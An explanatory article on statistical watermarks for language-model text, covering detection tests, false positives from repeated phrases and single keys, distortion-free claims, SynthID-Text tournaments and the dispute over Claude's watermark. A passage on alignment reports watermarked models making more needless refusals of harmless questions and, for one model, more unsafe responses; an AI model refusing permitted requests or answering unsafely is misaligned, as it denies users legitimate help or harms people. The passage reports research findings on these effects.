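Adding up scores reduces a text to one number. Goodness-of-fit tests use the whole set of keyed numbers to check whether they are consistent with an even spread between 0 and 1. In unmarked text, about a tenth of them should lie above 0.9 and a tenth below 0.1. In watermarked text with the weather probabilities, 27 per cent lie above 0.9 and only 0.5 per cent below 0.1. The chi-squared test counts how many numbers fall into each of several equal intervals and adds up the squared deviations from the expected counts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between x and the share of numbers below x, and the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1.

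*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such tests with the best available sum of scores. Three open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters continued 1,000 web documents from their first 50 tokens. The table gives the percentage of Gumbel-marked texts that each detector missed at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

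| Temperature | Tokens | Best sum of scores | Anderson–Darling | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| 0.3 | 400 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At the higher temperature, every method works and the differences are small. At the lower temperature, the goodness-of-fit tests gain much more from the second 200 tokens than the sum does. He and colleagues attribute part of this gain to repetition. Models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures, so the keyed numbers cluster at a few values, and a goodness-of-fit test detects this as a departure from an even spread. When He and colleagues removed the repeats, the tests lost a little power but remained comparable with the sums. Some of these tests are also more robust to deliberate editing.

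On 1,000 human-written web texts, the eight tests had false positive rates between 0.4 and 1.5 per cent, close to the target. But a test that gains power from repetition could wrongly flag a repetitive human text, such as a price list or a song, as watermarked. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision*, arguing that any power gained from repetition reduces control over false positives.

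### Checking text as it arrives

The tests so far assume that the length of the text is fixed before anyone looks at the total. A company that monitors an AI agent may want to check after every token and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It cannot reuse the 1 per cent threshold each time, because every check gives an unmarked text another chance to cross the threshold by luck, and a long enough text eventually will.

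Su, Wang and Zhao use e-processes to control false positives when a detector checks a text repeatedly. An e-process works like a gambler's capital in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 and bets on each token that the text is marked. If the text is unmarked, no strategy makes money on average, and Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however often the detector checks. A company that wants a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent can therefore stop and report a mark when the capital reaches 100.

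The simplest such game for the Gumbel-max rule comes from Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*. After each token, the detector multiplies its capital by

(1 − λ) × e^(λz)

where z is Aaronson's score and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. In unmarked text, e^(λz) averages 1/(1 − λ), so the game is fair. With λ = 0.4, the score of 1.90 for "overcast" raises the capital by 28 per cent, and a token with r = 0.40 reduces it by 26 per cent. The detector needs to store only its current capital, not the earlier scores.

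The number of tokens needed to detect the mark depends heavily on the size of the bet, λ. The logarithm of the capital grows on average by ln(1 − λ) + λ × (mean score) per token. With λ = 0.4 and the weather probabilities, the capital reaches 100 after about 23 tokens. When the mean score is 1.30, the same bet needs roughly 500 tokens, while a bet of 0.23 would need about 125. When the mean score is 1.05, a bet of 0.4 shrinks the capital over time and will probably never detect the mark. The best λ is 1 − 1/(mean score), but the detector does not know the mean score in advance. Luo and colleagues therefore also estimate λ as the text arrives, or spread the capital over several values. Su and colleagues adapt the whole shape of the bet to the keyed numbers seen so far, which requires keeping more of the history.

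Ville's inequality covers every possible fair game, so its limit of 1/α is often higher than a particular game needs. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this limit with one from simulation. The method runs the same game on many unmarked sequences, records the highest capital reached in each, and sets the limit near the top of these maxima. With 999 sequences and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the limit is the 990th smallest maximum. The simulated limit improved detection by an existing watermark detector without changing its bets. Its guarantee covers only texts up to the length used in the simulation, whereas Ville's inequality holds for any length.

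### Repeated phrases and false positives

All the calculations for unmarked text assume that the scores are independent, but repetition breaks this assumption. If a phrase occurs twice, its later tokens have the same keyed numbers, and therefore the same scores, both times. The detector then counts the same chance result twice.

Suppose that in an unmarked text of 200 tokens, one combination of context and token occurs 20 times. The other 180 scores are independent, but the repeated score is counted 20 times. The average total is still 200, while the standard deviation rises from 14 to 24. At the threshold of 234, the false positive rate is then about 8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Repetition increases the rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, because one high score counted 20 times can push the total over the threshold even when the other scores are ordinary.

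Fernandez and colleagues measured how often detectors flag unmarked text, using 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each. They tested every text with ten keys, which gave a million results for each watermark and context length. The detectors then in use, which relied on the bell curve and counted repeats, flagged far more unmarked texts than their stated rates allowed. The worst texts contained lists and formatting. An article about an insect genus contained a long run of line breaks and received a p-value of 10^(−21). That detector was for a different watermark, which favours a keyed subset of the vocabulary, but the cause was the same.

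Longer contexts repeat less often, but Fernandez and colleagues estimated that a detector would need a context length well above 8 to make its p-values reliable in this way, which would make the mark less robust to editing. They instead count each repeated item only once. The stricter version of this method skips any token whose context has already occurred. The other version skips a token only if the same token has already followed the same context, and it detects more marked texts because it keeps more scores. In the example, 181 scores remain, and the 1 per cent threshold falls to about 214. Counting repeats only once and using the Gamma distribution brought the measured false positive rates into line with the theory for every context length except zero, where they were still slightly too high.

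Ordinary prose needs the correction too. Cai and colleagues give the example of Gatsby saying "Why of course you can!" twice in a row. The phrase has six tokens, so with a context length of 3, its last three tokens receive the same scores both times. They also asked whether discarding repeats wastes evidence. For the Gumbel-max rule, they derived the score that performs best against the least favourable text when contexts repeat. Where such a score exists, it ignores the duplicates. If a different token follows the same context, the detector should keep its score, because that token has its own independent keyed number.

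### False positives with a single key

Removing repeats within a text does not remove the phrases that different texts share. The Gamma distribution describes the totals when we draw a new key for every text, but a provider uses one key for millions of texts. If that key gives high numbers to common phrases such as "of the", it will raise the totals of many human texts. A false positive rate averaged over keys can hide this. If nine keys in ten never produced a false positive and the tenth wrongly flagged 10 per cent of human texts, the average would still be 1 per cent.

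Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 keys on each of 12 collections of text, most with 10,000 passages. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, the Gumbel-max detector's actual rate averaged 0.95 per cent or less across keys on every collection. But around one key in ten exceeded 1.5 per cent on web text and computer code, and 14.7 per cent of keys did so on the worst collection. Testing TextSeal key by key, Dao and colleagues found almost as many bad keys as for the plain Gumbel-max rule, although Sander and colleagues had found no excess of false positives for TextSeal in a million Wikipedia passages. When the context was four preceding tokens instead of one, the bad keys disappeared on web text, but some remained on code, which often repeats the same short sequences.

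The provider could test its key on human writing and adjust the threshold. Dao and colleagues found that this works only for the kind of writing used in the test. After they adjusted each key's threshold on one collection of web text, almost no keys were bad on other passages from that collection, but 25.9 per cent were bad on the worst of the remaining collections.

A stricter threshold needs no such sample. To keep the overall risk at α, Dao and colleagues run the detector at a nominal rate of α²/4. The false positive rate averaged over keys is then at most α²/4, so at most a share α/2 of the keys can have a rate above α/2. The chance of drawing such a key is at most α/2, and the chance that any other key wrongly flags a given text is also at most α/2, so the two risks add up to at most α. For α = 1 per cent, the nominal rate is 0.0025 per cent. At this setting, none of the 1,000 keys had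 a false positive rate above 1.5 per cent, and the share of marked texts that the Gumbel-max detector found fell from 98.6 to 95.3 per cent.

The loss is greater for short texts. With 200 tokens, the threshold rises from 234 to 263, and the detection rate for text with a mean score of 1.30 drops from 94 per cent to just over 40 per cent. Testing many keys on the same text, as a provider might do to identify a user, requires a further correction.

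## What the mark changes in the text and what it leaves alone

Averaged over random keys, the Gumbel-max rule gives each token exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. People who call a watermark "distortion-free" often mean more than this. Dathathri and colleagues found researchers using the term for several different properties, and they separate the claims by how much text each one covers:

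- One token: each token keeps its original probability, given the text before it.
- One text: every possible complete response keeps its original probability.
- Many texts: every possible series of responses, all written with the same key, keeps its original probability.

All three claims are about averages over random keys. A mark that satisfies the many-texts claim also satisfies the other two, but the one-token claim guarantees neither of the others.

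Suppose a model is writing a weather diary and twice reaches the same context, where "grey" and "overcast" are equally probable. An ordinary model writes the same word both times in half the diaries and different words in the other half. Under the plain Gumbel-max rule, the keyed numbers are the same on both occasions, so the words always match. Half the keys give "grey" twice and the other half give "overcast" twice. Each word still has a probability of 0.5, so the one-token claim holds, but the one-text claim fails because diaries with different words in the two places never appear.

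The claim about many texts fails when two people send the same prompt. With a fixed key, both responses begin with the same token, so their second tokens match too, and so on to the end.

### Identical answers and loops

*GumbelSoft* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured this repetition by giving the chatbot model Llama2-7b-chat 20 prompts, 50 times each. Its measure was Self-BLEU, which tracks how much each answer overlaps with the others and equals 1 when all are identical. The plain rule scored 1.000, so a user who dislikes a recommendation and regenerates it would get the same one again. The repetition also reveals the mark to people without the key, since ordinary sampling would almost never produce 50 identical long answers.

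The rule can create loops within a single text. Suppose a model has just repeated a phrase and would repeat it again with probability 0.6. With ordinary sampling, the chance of ten further repetitions is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. With the plain rule, the keyed numbers that led to the last repetition recur and lead to another, unless the growing text has shifted the model's probabilities enough to change which token is selected.

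### Leaving out the mark when a context recurs

Dathathri and colleagues prevent these loops with repeated context masking. Before each token, the software checks whether it has already used the last k tokens as a context. If so, it draws the token with ordinary randomness. Otherwise, it uses the key and adds the context to a list. A setting K determines how long the list lasts. With K = 1, the software clears the list after every response, which is enough for the one-text claim. With a larger K, it also keeps contexts from earlier responses, and the guarantee covers K responses together.

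Masking within one response (K = 1) barely weakens detection, because a careful detector already ignores repeated contexts to avoid false positives. But it hardly helps with identical answers, because under the Gumbel-max rule two responses to the same prompt still match at least until a context recurs within the response. A larger K separates them, but it leaves more tokens unmarked, and the detector cannot tell which ones to ignore because it does not have the list. If the software never cleared the list, a stock phrase would carry the mark only the first time the model wrote it. Dathathri and colleagues used K = 1 in most of their experiments, with a context length of four, and accepted some loss of variety between responses. Their scheme, which chooses tokens through a keyed knockout tournament, lost less variety than the Gumbel-max rule at the same detection rate.

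### GumbelSoft and two simpler remedies

Fu and colleagues compared three ways of making answers to the same prompt differ. The simplest gives each token a fixed probability of being drawn without the key. One different token changes the contexts that follow, so the answers soon diverge, but the unkeyed tokens add no evidence of the watermark.

Another method takes the list of keyed numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, and rotates it by a random number of places, so each token gets a number meant for another. The detector is not given the shift, so it has to try them all. This gives unmarked text many more chances to score highly by luck.

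GumbelSoft, the method that Fu and colleagues recommend, changes how the software picks the winner. The plain rule chooses the token with the largest total ln p_v + g_v, where g_v = −ln(−ln r_v) is the Gumbel noise from the key. GumbelSoft instead draws token v with probability proportional to

e^((ln p_v + g_v)/τ)

where τ is a second temperature. When τ is close to zero, the largest total almost always wins. A larger τ gives close runners-up a chance, and since these tend to have high keyed noise too, they still provide evidence of the mark.

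The GumbelSoft detector adds up the g_v values of the tokens that appear. In unmarked text, g_v averages 0.577. When the plain rule chooses a token of probability p, the average is 0.577 − ln p, so the average excess per step equals the entropy in nats. For "grey", "overcast" and "damp" this is 1.03, compared with 0.78 for Aaronson's score. But the standard deviation in unmarked text is also larger, at 1.28 compared with 1 for Aaronson's score, so the two scores detect the mark about equally well.

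The table gives results for 100 tokens from Llama2-7b-chat. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first five rows use Aaronson's score.

| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | AUROC | Marked texts missed at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | 1.000 | 0.905 | 57% |
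| 20% of tokens without the key | 0.767 | 0.871 | 69% |
| 40% of tokens without the key | 0.676 | 0.816 | 81% |
| Shift of up to 30 places | 0.902 | 0.742 | 83% |
| Shift of up to 200 places | 0.689 | 0.644 | 90% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.3 | 0.745 | 0.911 | 57% |
| GumbelSoft, τ = 0.5 | 0.680 | 0.912 | 57% |

GumbelSoft makes the answers about as varied as drawing 40 per cent of tokens without the key, and it barely reduces detection. The miss rates are high throughout because the chat model's answers have little entropy. When the base model Llama2-7b continued web text, GumbelSoft with τ = 0.3 missed 0.1 per cent of marked passages of the same length.

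However, the one-token claim doesn't hold for GumbelSoft, as it does for the other two remedies. GumbelSoft's extra draw is equivalent to adding a second set of Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, that does not come from the key. The total noise is then stronger than the model's temperature calls for, so improbable tokens are chosen too often. With τ = 0.5 and only two possible tokens, a token with probability 0.9 is chosen only about 87 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues report a slight increase in perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. They did not test quality in any other way.

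### A mark that repeated questions do not reveal

Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard by adapting the sealed-box game for pseudorandom functions. The box contains either the original model or a watermarked version, and the player must tell which. The player can send any number of prompts to both the box and the original model, choosing each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. A mark is undetectable if no player with a feasible amount of computation can identify the model in the box noticeably more often than by guessing. The plain Gumbel-max rule fails this test when a player sends the same open-ended prompt twice. An undetectable mark also cannot reduce quality in any way that such a player could measure, because the player could use the difference to identify the model.

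Their construction begins with a mark that works for a single response. The software represents each token as a string of bits, about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000, and chooses one bit at a time. For a bit that should be 1 with probability p, it takes a secret random number u between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if u ≤ p and 0 otherwise. The detector scores a 1 as −ln u and a 0 as −ln(1 − u). The average score per bit is 1 in unmarked text and 1 plus the bit's entropy, in nats, in marked text.

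A second response needs new secret numbers, and the detector has to be able to reconstruct them. The provider could number its responses and compute u from the key, the response number and the position of the bit. It would then have to keep a count across all its servers, and the detector would have to try every number used so far. A long random label would avoid the count, but the detector would still need to learn the label from the text. Christ and colleagues solve this by using the beginning of each response as its label:

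1. Draw bits with ordinary randomness, and add up −log₂ of the probability of each bit drawn.
2. When the sum reaches a set number λ, save everything written so far as the label.
3. Compute every later u from the key, the label and the position, and use it to choose the bit.

A particular beginning that reaches λ has a probability of at most 2^(−λ). With λ = 128, a billion responses to the same prompt would almost certainly all have different labels, so the keyed numbers do not recur. The detector has no record of where the label ends, so it tries every possible beginning and tests the n bits that follow. It reports a mark if their total score exceeds n + λ√n.

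A response whose accumulated entropy never reaches λ bits stays unmarked. With λ = 128, a text with the weather probabilities at every step begins with about 86 unmarked tokens, while one as predictable as "The ball rolls down the hill" begins with about 1,600. Christ and colleagues prove that any undetectable scheme has to leave responses with very little entropy unmarked.

The detection threshold is also so high that, with λ = 128, the weather text would need roughly 260,000 tokens to exceed it. The threshold formula is designed for a proof. Setting the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million instead would reduce the requirement to around a thousand tokens. The Gumbel-max rule needs about 90 tokens for the same text at the same false positive rate. Splitting tokens into bits accounts for much of the difference, because each near-certain bit adds random variation to the total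 but almost no evidence.

Christ and colleagues also describe a version that starts a new label whenever enough new entropy has accumulated, so the detector can work on an excerpt. A provider could publish the key, which would let anyone detect the mark, but the text would be just as good for every purpose that does not involve the key.

According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), nobody had yet tested the scheme experimentally, and slow generation might make it impractical. As a compromise, the paper proposes applying Aaronson's rule only when the preceding k tokens have enough entropy. Outsiders can test for a fixed key by making a model write a predictable phrase repeatedly and checking what comes next. Under the compromise, those phrases would not activate the key, but the mark would be weaker because fewer tokens would carry it.

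### What readers noticed

Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affected response quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. Among users who left feedback, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01 per cent higher for the watermarked model, and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

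In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side. The answers came from Google's open model Gemma 7B-IT, which was given 3,000 questions requesting simple explanations of difficult topics. Raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Scores on automated benchmarks showed no difference either.

Both human tests used SynthID-Text in its one-text configuration, not the plain Gumbel-max rule. The tests are good evidence that individual answers did not get noticeably worse, but they don't measure variety, because a person rating one answer can't tell whether another user got the same one. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gives no sample sizes or scores.

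### Changes in refusals and truthfulness

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, looked at behaviour that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might miss. They compared four models in detail and ran further tests on others, mostly at temperature 1. The models ranged from 1.5 to 27 billion parameters.

One of the two watermarks was the Gumbel-max rule. The other, KGW, uses the key and the preceding tokens to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list" and raises the model's raw outputs for those tokens. KGW therefore changes the probability distribution even for a single token.

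On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both marks lowered the scores of the four models in the main comparison, KGW more than Gumbel. The effects on refusals varied by model. The models were tested on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Phi-3-Mini's rate of needless refusals rose by 14.2 per cent with KGW and 43.5 per cent with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's rate fell by 7.0 and 9.1 per cent, while its unsafe responses rose by 1.2 and 3.9 per cent. The refusal rates of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B hardly changed.

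The Gumbel results are surprising because the rule preserves every token's probability. If no context recurs within a response, the rule cannot change the refusal rate averaged over keys. A shift as large as Phi-3-Mini's must therefore come from the particular keys used, repeated contexts or the implementation. Verma and colleagues argue that the mark restricts the randomness of sampling and so changes the path a response takes.

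A single key could have this effect through the first word of each answer. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same marker for the start of the model's turn, so the last k tokens may be identical for all prompts. Suppose a model has the same first-token probabilities on each of 1,000 harmless questions, including a 0.3 probability of beginning a refusal. The same keyed numbers then choose the same first token every time. The model refuses all 1,000 questions under three keys in ten and none under the rest, so a provider that uses one key never sees the 30 per cent refusal rate that holds on average over keys. Real questions differ more than this, which would make the effect smaller. Masking with K = 1 would not prevent it, because the software clears its list after each response.

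Verma and colleagues propose generating two to four marked answers and returning the one that a reward model, a program trained to rate answers, scores highest. This brought truthfulness and safety back to the unmarked models' levels, and sometimes above them, without harming detection. The plain Gumbel-max rule would produce the same answer each time, so they added some unkeyed randomness, which means the method is no longer strictly distortion-free. Generating several answers also takes more computation. Choosing the best of four answers would probably improve an unmarked model too, so the method compensates for the mark's effects without removing their cause.

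### The dispute over Claude's prose

The technology blogger John Gruber responded angrily to Anthropic's August 2026 explanation of its watermark. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), he argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so "He leaped at the chance" differs from "He jumped at the opportunity". He wants a model to choose the best words it can every time, and he reasoned that a mark that depends on word choice must sometimes make a worse word more likely and the best one less likely. He also dismissed the Gemini ratings, arguing that nobody gives a thumbs-down because a chatbot wrote "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better.

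Gruber described the mark as a green list, and his objection has some force against green lists. In one setting that Verma and colleagues used, a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the mark adds 2 to each green token's raw output. A word with probability 0.9 and one alternative then has an average probability of about 0.85. A commenter on Aaronson's blog suggested that Gruber had relied on an article that mainly demonstrates green lists, whereas Anthropic had chosen a scheme that preserves the probabilities. Anthropic's explanation may have added to the confusion by referring to the watermark's "nudge".

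Aaronson replied that the watermark had no original document to damage, because before sampling there was only "a cloud of probabilities", from which the software would have picked one text at random anyway. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz added that ordinary sampling software already uses pseudorandom numbers, so the mark replaces one pseudorandom source with another. He agreed that marking a deterministic model would make its output at least slightly worse. The blogger Sean Goedecke likewise called the fear of losing the best token a misunderstanding, because the mark only uses randomness the sampler already had.

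These replies are strongest when they rely on the mark leaving the probabilities unchanged, not on the possible words being equally good. Anthropic wrote that the choice between "overcast" and "grey" usually matters little to the reader, and Gruber took this as evidence that the company didn't care about words. But the mathematical argument works even if "overcast" is clearly better. If the model would write "overcast" 30 per cent of the time without the mark, it does so equally often with the mark, averaged over keys.

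Daniel Jalkut, a friend of Gruber's, argued more loosely in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that every candidate is an acceptable choice for the model, so favouring one over another is as likely to improve the text as to harm it. The same reasoning would justify green lists, even though they select improbable words more often than the model's own probabilities would. Alex Meiburg, a reader of Aaronson's blog, gave a more careful illustration. In his example, two copies of a model each write a possible next sentence, and a coin toss decides between them. Replacing the coin with a secret rule that behaves like one leaves a trace in the choices, but both sentences are still ordinary model output, and each copy's sentence is equally likely to be chosen.

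In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber accepted that models sample at random and that always taking the most probable token makes prose worse. He still thought the mark was highly unlikely to be harmless, because ordinary randomness is meant to improve the writing and keyed randomness has another purpose. He said he was open to being proven wrong and expected supporters to show examples if they could. For a single draw in a fresh context, though, the purpose of a random number does not affect how often each word appears. Examples would not settle the matter, because two unmarked answers to the same prompt also differ, and one is often better. A fair test has to compare many marked answers with many unmarked ones, as Google DeepMind did. Gruber is right that thumbs ratings are too crude to detect a small loss of style, but the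 side-by-side comparison tested quality more directly.

Gruber also said he would object even if the mark did not harm the prose, because companies apply it without the user's consent and only they can check for it. Anthropic has said it will offer a detection service, which would let others check a text, but it applies the mark to all users of the new models.

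## Other watermarks built on keyed randomness

A green-list watermark uses the key to change the model's probabilities, whereas the Gumbel-max rule uses it only to draw from them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the green-list scheme two months after Aaronson's Austin lecture. Most later papers compare their methods with one scheme or the other.

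In the strictest version, the software uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary randomly into a green half and a red half, and it never writes a red token. People who don't know the lists pick red about half the time, so an unmarked text of 20 tokens has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing no red tokens. But the ban damages predictable text, because the software can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is red.

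The usual version favours green tokens but still allows red ones. It adds a constant δ to the network's raw output for each green token, which multiplies the token's probability by e^δ before the software rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With δ = 2, the factor is 7.4. If "overcast" is the only green word among "grey", "overcast" and "damp", its probability rises from 0.3 to 0.76. A red token that was nearly certain is still usually chosen. If its probability was 0.99 and the only alternative is green, it appears 93 per cent of the time.

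These changes don't cancel out over many keys. If each weather word is independently green under half of the keys, the probabilities average 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the most likely word becomes less likely and the other two become more likely.

The detector counts green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of n tokens contains γn of them on average, and the test measures how many standard deviations the actual count lies above this:

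z = (number of green tokens − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when z exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, this requires at least 129 green tokens. Watermarked texts of that length from OPT-1.3B, with δ = 2, contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the test detected 98.4 per cent of these texts. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, typically because the model had reproduced memorised text.

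A watermark that changes the model's probabilities can mark text written without any random draw, which no distortion-free scheme can do. When the model used beam search, a deterministic method that compares several partial continuations and keeps the most probable, the test detected 99.6 per cent of the texts.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text preserves the probabilities of each single token, as the Gumbel-max rule does, but it chooses the token through a knockout tournament. For each candidate, the key supplies m bits, each 0 or 1, in place of one number between 0 and 1. The version that Dathathri and colleagues use in Gemini works as follows:

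1. Use the key and the last k tokens to compute m bits for each candidate, one for each round.
2. Draw 2^m tokens from the model's distribution with ordinary randomness, allowing repeats.
3. Pair them at random. In each pair, the token with the larger bit for round 1 advances, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. Pair the winners and compare their bits for round 2. Continue until one token remains, and write it.

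With two rounds, the tournament starts with four draws. Suppose the weather words have the bits in this table.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Bit for round 1 | Bit for round 2 | Probability after round 1 | Probability after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| damp | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

If the draws are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp", in that order, then "overcast" beats the first "grey" and "damp" beats the second. In the final round, "damp" has the larger bit, so the software writes "damp". Different draws can produce a different winner, and if all four were "grey", the software would write "grey" whatever the bits were.

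The last two columns take all possible draws into account. In one round, a token's probability changes from p_v to

p_v × (1 + b_v − q)

where b_v is the token's bit and q is the total probability of the tokens whose bit is 1. In round 1, q is 0.5, so the probability of "damp" rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Both b_v and q average one half over random keys, so the bracket averages 1 and each token keeps its probability. The formula also makes long tournaments practical. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion draws, but software can update the whole distribution round by round and draw once at the end.

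The balance depends on having exactly two competitors in each match. Consider a word with probability 0.9 and one alternative. If the word has the higher bit, it wins unless every draw is the alternative, so its probability is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. If the alternative has the higher bit, the word wins only if every draw is the word, so its probability is 0.9² = 0.81. The average is 0.9, the word's original probability. With three competitors, the figures become 0.999 and 0.729, which average 0.864. The bits are equal under half of the keys and then have no effect, so the word's overall probability falls to 0.882. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-competitor setting, which Gemini uses, non-distortionary, and settings with more competitors distortionary. Extra competitors make the watermark stronger but reduce quality somewhat.

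The simplest SynthID-Text detector averages the bits of all the tokens in a text, over all rounds. The average is one half in unmarked text. In marked text, the first round's bit averages

1/2 + (1 − Σ p_v²)/4

which is 0.655 for the weather words and 0.505 for a token with probability 0.99 and one alternative. Later rounds contribute less, because the earlier ones have already concentrated the probability on fewer tokens. Other detectors therefore give early rounds more weight. The one that Dathathri and colleagues used in most experiments is a Bayesian scoring function, which learns from marked and unmarked texts how to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark.

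### How the tournament compares with the Gumbel-max rule

Both schemes derive their keyed values from the last few tokens, preserve each token's probability when averaged over keys, and can be detected without the prompt or the model. Neither can mark a token whose probability is 1. Both need repeated-context masking to preserve the probabilities of a whole response.

Gumbel-max and tournament sampling differ in how far the key determines the choice of token. With Gumbel-max, the same key, context and probabilities always give the same token. Tournament sampling also uses ordinary randomness, so its choice can vary, although less with each added round. If two words are equally probable, two runs without a watermark choose different words half the time. With a fixed key, they do so 44 per cent of the time on average after one round, and less than 11 per cent after 30. Adding rounds therefore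 makes the watermark easier to detect but reduces variety.

Dathathri and colleagues compared the two schemes on answers to questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B generated the answers at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Both watermarks used a context length of four and masking within each response. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, SynthID-Text detected more marked texts of the same length. Its advantage was larger at low temperatures and smaller when entropy was high. In its distortionary setting, SynthID-Text also detected substantially more 200-token texts than green lists did for the same effect on perplexity.

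The tournament takes slightly more computation. On Google's hardware, Gemma 7B needed 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-round tournament, an increase of 0.57 per cent. The Gumbel-max rule added 0.26 per cent and green lists 0.28 per cent. The added time doesn't grow with the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the total for a larger one.

### Permute-and-flip decoding

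*Permute-and-Flip* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) changes how a model chooses each token from its raw outputs, then builds a watermark for the new method. The method comes from research on differential privacy, which studies how to publish results without exposing individual people's data.

Permute-and-flip decoding puts the vocabulary in random order, tosses a biased coin for each token in turn, and picks the first token that gets heads. For token v, the chance of heads is e^((u_v − u_max)/T), where u_v is its raw output, u_max is the largest raw output and T is the temperature. This equals p_v divided by the largest probability, so the coins for "grey", "overcast" and "damp" come up heads with probabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Averaged over the six possible orders, the words are picked with probabilities 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16, compared with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in ordinary sampling. The most likely word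 gains probability because a token that gets tails is not tried again. If the software put it back and picked again at random from the full vocabulary, the result would be ordinary sampling.

The same choice results from adding independent exponential noise to each u_v/T and taking the largest total. The Gumbel-max rule adds Gumbel noise instead. The watermark computes the exponential noise as −ln r_v from the keyed number r_v, so it chooses the token with the largest p_v/r_v. With the keyed numbers 0.40, 0.85 and 0.30 from the earlier weather example, the ratios are 1.25, 0.35 and 0.67, and the software writes "grey". Chosen tokens tend to have low keyed numbers with this watermark, so the detector adds up −ln r. In unmarked text, this sum follows the same Gamma distribution as Aaronson's total.

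The watermark needs its own decoder because exponential noise produces the probabilities 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16 with or without a key. For a single token, it is distortion-free only relative to unmarked permute-and-flip decoding. A provider that now uses ordinary sampling would have to accept a change in its model's text even before adding the watermark.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the change is worthwhile. If an error or attack shifts every raw output by at most δ, no token's log-probability changes by more than 2δ/T at temperature T under either permute-and-flip or ordinary sampling. At the same temperature, the tokens permute-and-flip chooses have an average raw output at least as high as those from ordinary sampling, and in some cases their average shortfall from the highest raw output is half as large. The table shows their results at a temperature of 1, with detection rates at a false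 positive rate of 1 per cent. Llama2-7B continued web text, and its chat version answered questions.

| Method | Perplexity, web text | Detected, web text | Perplexity, answers | Detected, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, unmarked | 12.47 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Permute-and-flip, unmarked | 8.94 | – | 1.65 | – |
| Green list | 16.62 | 99.1% | 2.20 | 59.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 11.41 | 98.8% | 1.70 | 85.8% |
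| Permute-and-flip, marked | 8.33 | 98.4% | 1.69 | 81.0% |

Lower perplexity is only weak evidence of better writing. Always taking the most probable token lowered perplexity to 1.14 on web text, but the text was highly repetitive. A lower temperature also reduces perplexity, and ordinary sampling at temperature 0.8 reached 4.23. At equal temperatures, permute-and-flip leaves less entropy for the mark, which explains its lower detection rate on answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the marks at temperatures where both methods choose the less probable of two tokens equally often. In that two-token calculation, the permute-and-flip mark was never weaker than the Gumbel mark and was slightly stronger in the middle of the range.

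### Watermarking as optimal transport

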